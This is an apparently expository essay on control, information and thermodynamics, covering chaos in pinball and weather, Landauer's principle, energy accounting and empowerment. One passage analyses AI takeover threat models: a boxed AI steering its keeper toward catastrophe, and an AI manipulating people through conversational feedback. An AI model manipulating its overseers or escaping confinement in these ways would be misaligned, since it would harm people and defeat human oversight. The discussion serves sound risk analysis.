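By design, the best controller sometimes flips a correct bit. For 70% accuracy, it flips the bit from 1 to 0 at a rate of 2.33 and from 0 to 1 at a rate of 0.43. A controller that never flipped a correct bit could reach the same accuracy, but it would need about 0.67 bits of information per unit of time instead of 0.49. It would need the extra information to make sure the bit was wrong before every flip, which 70% accuracy does not require.

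Leighton and colleagues derive these rates from a general method called the time-reversal protocol. The controller uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from the system's current state, how likely each possible previous state is. It then picks one of those states at random, according to these probabilities, and puts the system there. On average this runs the passive dynamics backwards. The protocol meets the bound exactly if the passive dynamics are the same everywhere, as they are for the bit. For other systems it comes close to the bound when the controller keeps the state within a narrow range, and they conjecture that it does well more generally.

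We can also use the bound to detect observation. If a bit flips once a second when left alone but is at 0 for 99% of the time, something is probably supplying at least 6.5 bits of information a second. To be sure, we need to measure the flip rates with the controller off, because a bit that flips from 1 to 0 far more readily than from 0 to 1 could spend 99% of its time at 0 without a controller.

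### Particles and bacteria

A second example shows that a controller can meet the data rate theorem's requirement and still be inaccurate. A jittering particle moves on a surface shaped like a Mexican hat, with a peak in the middle and a circular valley at distance 1 from it. The peak is unstable, and the theorem requires 2.9 bits per unit of the model's time to hold the particle there. At that rate, by Leighton and colleagues' formula, the particle's typical distance from the peak is at least 1, as far away as the valley. Keeping it within a typical distance of 0.1 takes 580 bits per unit of time.

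Holding the particle equally close to one point in the valley takes only 1% less information. The valley is stable, so the data rate theorem sets no minimum there, but the passive entropy rate is still about 574 bits. At this accuracy, nearly all the information goes into countering the jitter.

The bound also applies to bacteria that swim towards food. In the model, a bacterium moves at constant speed while its heading drifts at random, and its performance is the fraction of its speed in the right direction. When information is scarce, the highest possible fraction is √(İ/2D), where İ is the information rate in nats per second and D measures how fast the heading drifts. Doubling the speed of progress therefore takes four times the information. Estimates for real bacteria are around 0.01 bits a second. If D is 0.1 per second, a figure chosen for illustration, this rate allows progress at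 up to 19% of full speed. Reaching 95% would take about 1.4 bits a second.

*E. coli* swims straight for a while and then tumbles to a random new heading, which does much worse than the bound allows. Some other bacteria, including the one that causes cholera, reverse direction instead. For an organism that can sense only whether conditions are improving, Leighton and colleagues prove that reversing reaches the bound when information is scarce, and that remembering past states doesn't help. They think these species may have evolved the best strategy, but a bacterium with a single propeller at one end may reverse simply because that is what its motor can do.

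Leighton and colleagues' bound applies to holding a steady state, not to moving a system from one state to another by a deadline. It also places no constraint on an agent that aims to spread the states more widely than they would spread on their own, because the passive entropy rate can then be negative.

### Does chaos cap intelligence?

Some people conclude from chaos that even an unlimited intelligence would have limited power. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) supports this with a calculation. Three round disks of radius 2 cm stand near the top of a frictionless pinball table, with 5 cm gaps between them, and the ball bounces perfectly.

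Suppose the ball arrives a small distance d to one side of its expected path. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets a surface that has turned by an angle of at least d/R, where R is the radius. It therefore leaves at an angle that differs by at least 2d/R. Once it has crossed a gap of length L, it is at least 2Ld/R from the expected path, which is 5d. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows in 12 bounces to

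5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 2.4 cm,

more than the radius of a disk. Nobody can do much better by measuring more finely, because in quantum mechanics a more exact position means a less certain velocity. Improving a measurement from a millimetre to the width of an atom, a factor of ten million, buys only ten more bounces.

The same reasoning applies to weather. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical study of AI weather models, concludes that no model, whatever its design, can skilfully forecast individual weather systems once the initial errors have grown as large as the weather's normal variation.

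Heninger's result about prediction is correct, but he also concludes that without prediction "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well". Critics pointed out that his calculation leaves out the player. As Heninger himself describes, professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a high-scoring ramp, and wait for the ramp to return it. He sees this as avoiding chaos, while the critics see it as control, but under either description the 12-bounce limit doesn't cap their scores. His argument would also imply that people can't plan successfully around chaotic systems, since they can't predict them either, yet they still make plans that work.

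The critics also argued that a controller doesn't need a long forecast if it can act often, and that a small push can move a sensitive system a long way.

By the data rate theorem, if errors grow fivefold per bounce, a controller that could nudge the ball after every bounce would need log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits per bounce for each unstable direction, and the idealized table has only one. Heninger's factor of five is a minimum that ignores the spread in the ball's direction. Including that spread raises the factor to about 6.9 for a ball bouncing straight back and forth between two disks, which requires 2.8 bits. A ball moving at one metre per second makes about 20 bounces a second, so a camera would have to supply only about 50 or 60 useful bits a second.

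Forecasting 12 bounces also takes 2.3 bits per bounce, or 28 bits in all. But a forecaster must get all 28 bits from a single measurement of the starting position, which means locating the disk to within about the width of an atom. A controller collects the same information a little at a time, so it never needs that precision. Chaos limits how much of the future one measurement can cover, but not how much a series of measurements can cover.

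Some unstable systems can be stabilized without observation. An upside-down pendulum normally falls over, but vibrating its pivot up and down fast enough keeps it upright without a sensor. The vibration changes the dynamics so that small errors no longer grow.

### Small pushes in weather models

Researchers have tested the second point mostly on simplified models of the atmosphere. The best known is Lorenz's model of 1963, whose three variables trace out a shape like a butterfly. The state circles in one wing and switches to the other at irregular times. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz’s butterfly attractor*, tried to keep the state in one wing.

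Their controller received only noisy observations, one every eight time steps. After each observation it ran three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the state. If any forecast switched wings, the controller applied a series of small pushes, based on the difference between a forecast that switched and one that didn't. The results below are for 40 runs of 8,000 steps, with forecasts about four loops ahead.

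| Size of each push | Runs that stayed in one wing |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 21 |

The controller steered the system with pushes of 0.05, less than 4% of the typical observation error. Stronger pushes worked less well. Control failed when the pushes were in random directions, and mostly failed when forecasts covered less than two and a half loops.

The critics' two points therefore imply a trade-off. A small push works only if the system has time to amplify it, but the controller has to forecast over that time to know which way to push. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) confirms the trade-off in the same model. A controller that looked further ahead could use smaller pushes, while one that looked less far ahead could still succeed by pushing harder. Over the 300 steps of Miyoshi and Sun's longer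 forecasts, errors in Lorenz's model grow about 15-fold on average, so an early push can have the same effect as a much larger one later.

The goal also matters, because many paths satisfy a coarse target such as staying in one wing. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) has a similarly modest aim, which is to keep Lorenz's model chaotic at settings where the chaos would otherwise die out and the flow would settle into a steady rotation. Small adjustments each time one of the variables peaks are enough to do this despite noise. Another option is to intervene only when the danger is high. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) tests this in a noisy model with seasons, using the local rate at which nearby paths separate as one possible warning sign.

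A realistic storm is harder to control. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) simulated a tropical cyclone on a grid with points 5 km apart. Every hour for three days, their method used 100 one-hour forecasts to choose where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air. They aimed to weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. They tried six settings, from treating nearly the whole area around the storm to treating only the most promising spots, and all but the most selective weakened the storm.

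The treated area could be under 1,000 square kilometres at a time, compared with around 100,000 in an earlier study of cooling the ocean. But the interventions were still large. Removing half a gram of vapour per kilogram of air from the lowest 500 metres over 1,000 square kilometres means extracting about 300,000 tonnes of water. The test conditions were also favourable, because the controller used the same model that generated the storm and had dense, accurate observations. Sawada and colleagues present the method as a way to search for interventions, and don't claim to have shown that cyclones can be controlled.

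A climate target consists of averages, which can be predictable when the daily weather isn't. Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, warmed the oceans in an atmospheric model by 4 degrees and looked for a pattern of ocean cooling that would return land temperatures to normal. Their method calculates how the outcome would respond to a small change in the cooling. Chaos makes this calculation less reliable beyond two weeks and useless after about a month, so they optimized the cooling over eight-day periods, each starting where the last had ended. Over two years, this removed 92% of the warming on land.

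One of their comparisons suggests that this result did not depend on feedback. When they replaced the changing pattern with its average and held that constant, it worked equally well, to within the variation between runs. Once they had found the pattern, they could apply it without observing the system. The pushes also weren't small, averaging 3.4 degrees of cooling across the treated bands of ocean.

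There is much less evidence from outside simulations. Between 1962 and 1981, the American project Stormfury seeded hurricanes with silver iodide from aircraft, but couldn't establish that this weakened them. Japan has a research programme that aims to reduce heavy rainfall by 2050. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses AI weather models to search for interventions with less computation than conventional simulations need.

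### When feedback isn't available

Chaos sets a firm limit when the agent can't keep observing and correcting. On an ordinary pinball machine, the flippers can't reach a ball bouncing between the top disks. The player can still nudge the cabinet, although a tilt sensor limits how hard. If the rules forbid nudging, the player can't use the 2.3 bits per bounce to steer the ball, however good the camera is.

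Delay has a similar effect. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within 0.1 mm. If the controller responds within one bounce, the error grows to only 0.5 mm. If it takes a quarter of a second, roughly a human reaction time, the ball bounces five times and the error grows to 31 cm. To keep the error below 5 mm with that delay, the camera would have to locate the ball to within 0.0016 mm. A faster controller can therefore use much cruder sensors and weaker pushes.

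The limit also applies to an agent that acts once and then loses contact. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, which also published Heninger's essay, considers a story in which an AI confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with the AI's machines killing everyone. AI Impacts calls the story ridiculous, because chaos would break the chain somewhere. This is a good argument against a plan in which the AI takes one small action and never gets to correct it, but a poor one against an AI that stays connected. AI Impacts accepts the general point for weather, which it describes as partly controllable by someone who adjusts the inputs every day.

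Other agents can interrupt the loop as well. Those steering the same system with faster feedback can cancel a small push before it grows. They can also make themselves hard to predict by basing some of their decisions on random numbers.

AI Impacts also argues that an AI couldn't work out how to manipulate someone by simulating their brain in detail, because errors in a model of chaotic neurons would grow large in less than a second. But people manipulate each other without simulating any neurons, and in a conversation each reply gives the manipulator a new observation. AI Impacts still suspects that the ceiling on persuasion is fairly low. It suggests checking this against the most effective brainwashing people have managed, but had not done so when it published the page.

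## Accounting for energy: the thermodynamic cost of feedback

A controller uses energy for as long as it keeps observing and correcting. Most of that energy goes to motors, sensors and computers, which engineers can make more efficient. But some of it is unavoidable, because a controller has to store what it observes and eventually erase it to make room for new observations. The minimum energy this takes depends only on the temperature and on how many bits the observations provide. Physicists worked out this minimum while trying to resolve the paradox of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts molecules.

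### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

In the 19th century, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that operates a door between two containers of gas at the same temperature. The being lets fast molecules pass one way and slow ones the other, so one container heats up while the other cools, and an engine could run on the temperature difference. Working the door takes hardly any energy, so Maxwell's demon seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which no machine that returns to its starting state can do work just by drawing heat from surroundings at a single temperature. Touchette and Lloyd compare feedback controllers to the demon because the controllers also use information about a system to lower its entropy.

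In 1929, Leo Szilard reduced the demon's task to a single bit. His engine is a box that contains one molecule, at the same temperature T as its surroundings. It works in four steps:

1. Slide a partition into the middle of the box. The molecule is now equally likely to be in either half.
2. Observe which half it is in.
3. Tie a weight to the partition so that the molecule lifts the weight as it pushes the partition into the empty half. The molecule draws heat from the surroundings to replace the energy it gives up.
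4. Remove the partition once it reaches the end of the box. Everything except the weight is back where it started.

A single molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant. As its volume grows from V/2 to V, it does work of

W = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2,

which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K (27 °C). The third step requires the observation, because someone who didn't know where the molecule was would tie the weight to the wrong side half the time.

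An unreliable observation yields less work. Suppose the sensor is wrong one time in ten. The partition should then stop before the end of the box, because otherwise it would have to squeeze the molecule into zero volume whenever the sensor was wrong. The average work is greatest if the partition stops when the half that the sensor indicated has grown to 90% of the box. The engine gains 0.59 kT when the sensor is right and loses 1.61 kT when it is wrong, for an average gain of 0.37 kT, or 0.53 kT ln 2. The reading provides 0.53 bits, so the engine still gains kT ln 2 of work per bit.

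### Paying to clear the memory

Szilard suspected that the observation must use up the work that the engine gains, and in 1951 Léon Brillouin argued for this with a specific model. Most physicists now accept a different answer, from Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett. As *Feedback traps for virtual potentials* (2016) recounts, Landauer argued in 1961 that information always has a physical form, and Bennett later applied this to the demon. In principle, the demon can observe the molecule without doing any work, because it only copies the molecule's position into a blank memory, but it must do work to erase that memory afterward.

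Landauer's argument rests on the fact that the laws of motion never merge two detailed states into one. Erasing a bit sends both 0 and 1 to 0, so the detailed motion of the surroundings must preserve the difference between them. This raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat. The demon gains at most kT ln 2 of energy from each bit and must use at least that much to erase it.

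The same reasoning applies to agents that observe nothing. Touchette and Lloyd point out that when a blind policy lowers a system's entropy, the entropy of the controller and the environment must rise by at least as much. When the robot drives east until it hits the wall, the record of its starting position ends up as heat in the wall, the wheels and the floor. A blind policy therefore dissipates heat as it acts, whereas a sighted policy can delay this until it clears its memory. Either way, a robot that removes 2.25 bits of uncertainty about its room must dissipate at least 6.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K.

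### The Sagawa–Ueda inequalities

Szilard's engine is one example, and Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda found the general rule. Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, prove that the work a controller can extract from a system at temperature T satisfies

W_ext ≤ −ΔF + kT·I.

Here ΔF is the change in the system's free energy, the part of its energy available to do work. Without feedback, a system can do no more work than the free energy it loses. I is the mutual information between the system and the observation, in nats, and represents the extra work that feedback makes possible. A controller reaches the limit only if the system ends up in the same state whatever the observation was. This requirement resembles Touchette and Lloyd's condition for a policy that wastes no information.

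The costs to the controller appear in Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*:

W_measure ≥ ΔF_M − kT(H − I),

W_erase ≥ kT·H − ΔF_M.

H is the entropy of the record in the memory, also in nats. It can exceed I because some of the record may be noise. ΔF_M is the average rise in the memory's free energy as it goes from blank to holding a record. Both H and ΔF_M cancel when we add the two costs:

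W_measure + W_erase ≥ kT·I.

The table gives these limits for three memories, in units of kT, and the most work a Szilard engine could extract using the same observation.

| Memory and sensor | Measurement | Erasure | Total | Most work extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric memory, perfect sensor | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Symmetric memory, sensor wrong one time in ten | −0.325 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
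| Asymmetric memory, perfect sensor | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The negative cost in the middle row means the measurement could deliver work. The sensor's errors make the memory more random than it was when blank. A system can turn heat into work as it becomes more random, just as the molecule does when it spreads through the box.

The last row is Sagawa and Ueda's example. The memory is a particle in a box with two compartments, and the compartment for 0, which is also the blank state, is four times as large as the one for 1. Erasing the memory gives the particle more room on average, which exactly offsets the lost bit, so erasure takes no net work. But recording a 1 requires compressing the particle into the small compartment, so measurement takes kT ln 2 of work on average. The familiar statement that erasing a bit always takes kT ln 2 of work is therefore true only of symmetric memories,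 though no design can avoid the total work required for measurement and erasure together.

The extracted work minus the total work the feedback requires is at most −ΔF, which is the ordinary second law. *Fundamental Limits for Thermodynamic Control with Quantum Feedback* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for arbitrary quantum systems when acquiring, processing and resetting the information are included.

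### Testing the limits in the laboratory

An ordinary thermometer cannot detect 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. According to *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014), tests of the principle became possible partly because physicists learned to calculate work and heat from a particle's recorded path and the known forces on it.

*Information heat engine* (Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment that used feedback to turn information into free energy. The researchers fixed a pair of plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass surface at a single point so that the pair could rotate. An electric field gave the pair an energy landscape like a spiral staircase, with steps low enough that thermal motion sometimes carried the beads up one. Every 44 milliseconds, a camera and a computer checked the pair's angle. If it was within a chosen range, the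 computer shifted the landscape so that the beads tended to move on to the next step up instead of falling back.

When the computer responded within 1.1 milliseconds, the beads climbed the stairs. With long delays they went down, because they had moved on by the time the landscape changed. At the shortest delay, the computer found the beads in the chosen region in 5.9% of cycles, so each check provided 0.22 nats, or 0.32 bits. The beads gained 0.062 kT more free energy per cycle than the field supplied as work, which is 28% of the limit. *Lossless Brownian information engine* (2018) reports 98.5% for a bead in a laser trap, counting only the information the engine could use.

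*Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron* (Koski, Maisi and colleagues, 2014) came closer to Szilard's original design. The box is a pair of tiny metal islands at about 0.1 K, and an extra electron that can hop between them replaces the molecule. A detector registers which island the electron is on. A voltage then quickly lowers the energy of that island to trap the electron, and slowly returns to its starting value while the electron absorbs heat from the islands.

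Over 2,944 cycles, the engine extracted an average of 0.75 kT ln 2. In cycles where the voltage moved the right way, the average was 0.9 kT ln 2. With no measurement, the same procedure would have lost 1.55 kT ln 2 per cycle. These figures imply that the voltage moved the wrong way in about 3% of cycles, losing around 4 kT ln 2 each time. A reading with that error rate provides about 0.8 bits, so the engine extracted most of what the inequality allows. Koski and colleagues chose a fairly weak trap because a stronger one would have increased the energy lost to each mistake. The owner of a Szilard engine with a faulty sensor should stop the partition early for the same reason.

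The classic experiment on the heat released by erasing a bit dates from 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in detail. The memory was a glass bead in water, 2 micrometres across. A laser that switched rapidly between two points created two wells where the bead could rest. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier between the wells, pushed the bead towards one of them and raised the barrier again, so that the bead finished in the same well wherever it started. The average heat released fell towards kT ln 2 as they made the cycle longer.

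The experimenters had to move the bead slowly because of drag. Pulling a bead of this size through one micrometre of water in one second takes about 4.6 kT, more than six times the Landauer limit. Pulling it the same distance in 40 seconds takes 0.11 kT.

The erasure in this first test was only partial, because the bead sometimes ended up in the wrong well. Incomplete erasure has a lower minimum dissipation. If it works 95% of the time, the minimum is 0.49 kT instead of 0.69 kT. The 2014 feedback-trap experiment was an attempt at a more precise test. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers moved electric charge through a resistor without destroying any information and dissipated much less than kT ln 2. The minimum dissipation therefore seems to come from erasing information, not from handling it in general.

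### Why an engine at full power needs unlimited information

The second law sets a minimum on the information an engine needs, but the actual requirement can be far higher. Leighton and colleagues show this for an engine that lifts a bead against gravity. A laser trap holds the bead, and when thermal motion carries it upwards, the controller raises the trap. The controller must do no work on the bead on average, so the energy for the climb has to come from heat in the surrounding water.

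Let q be the rate at which the engine extracts heat, in units of kT per second, and İ the information rate in nats per second. The second law requires only that q ≤ İ. From their bound on steady-state control, Leighton and colleagues derive a stricter limit:

q + τ(q/δ)² ≤ İ / (1 + τİ),

where τ is the time the bead takes to settle in the trap and δ is its weight in scaled units. However large İ becomes, the right-hand side stays below 1/τ, so the output has a ceiling that the engine can approach but never reach. With settings taken from actual experiments (τ = 0.8 milliseconds and δ = 0.8), the minimum information rates are as follows.

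| Share of the maximum output | Second law, in bits per second | Leighton and colleagues, in bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 | 1,100 |
| 90% | 880 | 11,000 |
| 99% | 970 | 120,000 |
| 100% | 980 | Unlimited |

The reason is that, under the rule against doing work, the faster the bead climbs, the less its distance from the centre of the trap can vary. At the maximum speed the distance cannot vary at all, and keeping a jittering bead at an exact distance takes unlimited information.

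Experimenters have used a protocol in which every movement of the trap must leave the bead's energy unchanged. In simulations of this protocol, the information cost also grew without limit, and the output stayed well below the ceiling. A controller that could add energy to the bead and recover it later did much better.

Leighton and colleagues also show that a controller whose actions depend only on its own internal state must release heat at a rate of at least kT times the passive entropy rate. For the noisy bit that needs 6.5 bits of information a second to stay at 0 for 99% of the time, this minimum is 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ watts at 300 K.

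### How often it pays to look

Once we include the cost of memory, a controller can also observe too often. Mottes and Brenner (2026), in *Optimal feedback control under stepwise equilibration and partial observation*, study a bead in a trap that a controller must move a fixed distance in N cycles. In each cycle the bead settles, a sensor measures its position, and the controller moves the trap. With r cycles left, the best new position for the trap is

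(r − 1)/r × (estimated position of the bead) + 1/r × (target).

The controller mostly follows the bead at first, gaining energy from its random movements, and ends exactly on target. In units of kT, the average work it has to do on the bead is

W = d²/2N − (χ/2)(N − A), where A = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

The first term is the energy needed for transport, with the distance d measured in units of the bead's typical jitter. The second is the energy gained from information, where χ is the share of the jitter's variance that the sensor can resolve. With enough cycles, W becomes negative, and the controller seems to produce unlimited energy.

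This disappears when we add the energy needed to record and erase each measurement, which is at least ½ ln[1/(1 − χ)] in the same units. The table uses Mottes and Brenner's example of d = 6 and χ = 0.5. The last column is for a blind controller that moves the trap in N equal steps.

| Cycles | Work on the bead | Minimum cost of memory | Total | Blind controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.00 | 0.35 | 18.35 | 18.00 |
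| 12 | −0.72 | 4.16 | 3.43 | 1.50 |
| 100 | −23.52 | 34.66 | 11.13 | 0.18 |

Total energy use is lowest at 12 cycles. With fewer cycles, each jump of the trap wastes energy, and with more, the measurements use more energy than they save. Mottes and Brenner prove that such an optimum exists for any sensor.

However, the blind controller does better in every row. Each measurement eventually yields 0.25 kT of work but requires at least 0.35 kT, partly because a controller that can only move the trap can't use all the information from the sensor. So the optimum is only the best number of cycles if every cycle includes a measurement. Saving energy isn't a good reason to measure in this model. A controller might still need measurements to deal with disturbances that the model leaves out, such as somebody bumping the table.

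### Where to draw the accounting boundary

The apparent free energy in Mottes and Brenner's work and in Toyabe's climbing beads comes from not counting the energy the controller uses. Toyabe and colleagues state that their demon was a set of ordinary laboratory devices, which consumed energy so that the beads could gain some. The beads gained energy at a rate of about 6 × 10⁻²¹ watts. If the computer drew 100 watts, it used more than 10²² times as much.

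Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose rules for such accounts. They start from an energy balance for everything inside a stated boundary:

energy consumed = heat released + change in internal energy + work exported + energy stored for later.

Landauer's limit applies to heat, but a meter usually measures energy consumed. The two are about equal only when the other terms in the energy balance are small. For instance, a robot that ends its run at the top of a ramp has stored some of the energy it consumed.

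They then define two measures in bits per joule. The first, for learning, is the new information that an agent's internal state holds about its environment, divided by the energy consumed. The second, for control, is empowerment (the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to what it later observes) divided by the energy those actions take.

The choice of boundary can change such a ratio enormously. Suppose that on each trip the robot in the eight-room building uses 40 joules in its motors and 400 in its computer and sensors, and the dispatcher's radio signal takes a thousandth of a joule. The dispatcher's commands have a capacity of 2.25 bits, which gives 2,250 bits per joule if we count only the signal, 0.056 if we count only the motors and 0.005 if we count everything. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend counting everything by default, because the commands would do nothing without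 the rest of the system. They also want idle power reported separately, because otherwise the ratio depends on how much energy the agent uses when it does nothing.

In their most instructive example, an environment contains n random bits and an agent brings in n memory bits, all set to 0. For each pair, the agent flips the memory bit if the environment's bit is 1, so the memory ends up holding a perfect copy. The operation is reversible, because repeating it restores the blank memory, so an agent that works slowly enough can release arbitrarily little heat. The number of bits per joule therefore has no upper limit.

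The missing work was done outside the boundary, where somebody had to prepare the blank memory. Blank memory is a kind of fuel that can supply up to kT ln 2 of work per bit, and an agent that keeps taking in fresh memory is using it up. A gigabyte can supply only 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules at 300 K. To complete the energy accounts, we can either count the blank memory as an input or require the agent to return its memory to its starting state by the end of each episode. Takahashi and Hayashi also recommend reporting bits per second, since the copy that uses almost no energy would take almost forever.

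Two language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters and trained on the same text, illustrate these rules. The larger model encodes a test text in an average of 2.98 bits per token (a word or part of one), compared with 3.44 for the smaller, which saves about 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training the larger model took an estimated 7.3 billion joules, compared with 2.9 billion for the smaller, so over those billion tokens each extra joule saved about 0.1 bits.

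We can use this figure to compare training methods on the same test, but it isn't a physical efficiency. A test text ten times as long would give ten times the savings for the same training energy, so comparing 0.1 with the Landauer limit of 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule would be meaningless.

### From molecules to robots

At 300 K, one watt can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second. Takahashi and Hayashi assume that real training hardware performs 2.5 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per joule. Each operation therefore uses 4 × 10⁻¹² joules, about 1.4 billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. An operation may erase many bits, but even if it erased a thousand, the hardware would use over a million times the minimum. A chip ten times as efficient would still use over 100,000 times the minimum.

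Cooling the computer doesn't get around the limit. Erasing a bit at 3 K releases a hundredth as much heat as at 300 K, but moving that heat to surroundings at 300 K takes a refrigerator at least 99 times as much energy in work, which brings the minimum total back to kT ln 2 at 300 K. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing intermediate results, could in principle go below the limit per operation.

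The limit is large relative to the energies that molecular machines work with. In Toyabe's experiment, the barriers between the steps were about 3 kT high, so the limit for a single bit was almost a quarter of a barrier. Cells run many of their molecular motors on ATP, which releases roughly 20 kT per molecule. That is enough to erase about 29 bits, so a motor that had to record and erase 30 bits for every ATP molecule would have no energy left to move anything.

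Landauer's limit is negligible for a robot. Rolling 20 kilograms over 10 metres of floor takes roughly 40 joules of motor energy, which is 6 × 10²¹ times the minimum for removing 2.25 bits of uncertainty. The motors have to overcome friction, and they use more energy when the robot drives faster or climbs a ramp, but the number of rooms the dispatcher is choosing among makes no difference. Landauer's limit depends only on the number of bits, which grows very slowly with the number of possible outcomes. Picking out one outcome from 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones takes 332 bits, for which the minimum is about 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or one ten-trillionth of the energy needed to lift a one-gram weight by a millimetre.

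Measuring a large system's power use therefore can't show how much it observes. Landauer's limit would allow a device that draws one watt to use 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second, far more than any camera supplies. The pinball controller needs 50 or 60 useful bits a second, for which the minimum power is less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts.

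## Measuring what an agent could bring about: empowerment

Empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent could choose among. We can't work this out for a robot's dispatcher from the robot's electricity meter, or from a record of past trips, since the dispatcher may never have used most of the commands. Unlike optimization power, empowerment doesn't require ranking outcomes, so we can calculate it for a system whose goal we don't know, or that has none.

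### The definition, and a robot on a grid

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define the measure as the capacity of the channel from an agent's next n actions to what its sensors register afterwards:

empowerment = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S), over all distributions p(a₁, …, aₙ).

Because empowerment is a maximum over the ways an agent could act, even an agent that never moves can have high empowerment. S is a sensor reading because Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that an animal or robot could apply to itself. In their example, a neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the result. The state of the surroundings is a better choice of S for measuring what a system could do to them, because then effects the system can't perceive also count.

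The probabilities must describe what happens when the agent freely chooses each action, as in an experiment. Records of past behaviour can be misleading. People carry umbrellas when it rains, so umbrellas and rain have high mutual information, but carrying an umbrella doesn't cause rain. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) therefore define the channel by intervening on the actions, in a review also called *Empowerment*.

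When each sequence of actions has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. Suppose a robot on a large square grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. If it moves against a wall, it stays where it is. In three steps it can carry out 5³ = 125 sequences of actions, but many of them end in the same cell.

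| Surroundings | Cells the robot can reach in three steps | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 25 | 4.6 |
| Corridor one cell wide | 7 | 2.8 |
| Walls on all four sides | 1 | 0 |

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also published in 2005 by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, shows that the robot can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps on an open floor. This number depends on which actions are available. If the robot couldn't stay put, it would always be an odd number of moves from its starting cell after three steps, so it could reach only 16 cells, for 4 bits.

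Klyubin and colleagues also put a box on the grid and gave the robot five steps, which give it an empowerment of 5.93 bits on an open floor. A fixed box obstructs the robot and lowers this to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the robot can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the robot can now choose the box's final position as well as its own. But if the sensor detects only the robot's position, empowerment with the pushable box is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as on an open floor.

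### Knowledge and feedback

An agent that knows little about its surroundings may have little control over them, as the password example showed. Salge and colleagues explain that, in general, an agent that knows the state of its surroundings has empowerment, averaged over those states, at least as high as an agent that knows only part of the state, which in turn has at least as much as an agent that knows nothing about it.

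This makes it easy to overestimate an agent's empowerment. An analyst who reads the password in the system's code and treats it as part of the known state will calculate an empowerment of a million bits, even if the agent doesn't know the password.

In the original, open-loop definition, the agent chooses all n actions in advance. In the closed-loop form, later actions can depend on what the agent has seen. Suppose the revolving door sends the robot to the left or right wing at random, a dispatcher then has it stay or cross over, and we count only the wing where it ends up. A dispatcher who must choose in advance has zero empowerment, because the final wing is random either way. A dispatcher who can watch the door first has one bit, because they can choose the final wing.

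A quantity called directed information extends the definition to the whole path of states:

closed-loop empowerment = max Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁), summed over the steps t.

Each term is the information the actions so far give about the new state, beyond what the earlier states give. When the whole path counts, the dispatcher in the door example has one bit even without feedback, because anyone who sees both the door and the final wing can work out what the order was. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most cases, but in the door example it accounts for all of the dispatcher's influence over the final outcome.

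### Calculating it exactly

When results are uncertain, counting them isn't enough. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the capacity by repeatedly adjusting the probability of each action:

1. Start with all actions equally likely.
2. Calculate the distribution of outcomes, p(s), that this mixture of actions produces.
3. For each action, calculate d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)], which measures how much the outcomes of that action stand out from the mixture.
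4. Multiply each action's probability by 2^d(a), rescale so that the probabilities sum to one, and return to step 2.

The capacity lies between the average of d(a) over the current mixture and the largest d(a), so we can stop when these two values are close.

Suppose a robot obeys the commands "left" and "right" perfectly, and goes left or right at random when told "either". At the start each command has probability 1/3. The values of d are 1, 1 and 0, so the average is 0.67 bits. One update changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and raises the average to 0.80, and a second raises it to 0.89. The algorithm converges on a capacity of one bit as the probability of "either" falls to zero, so the third command doesn't increase the dispatcher's influence.

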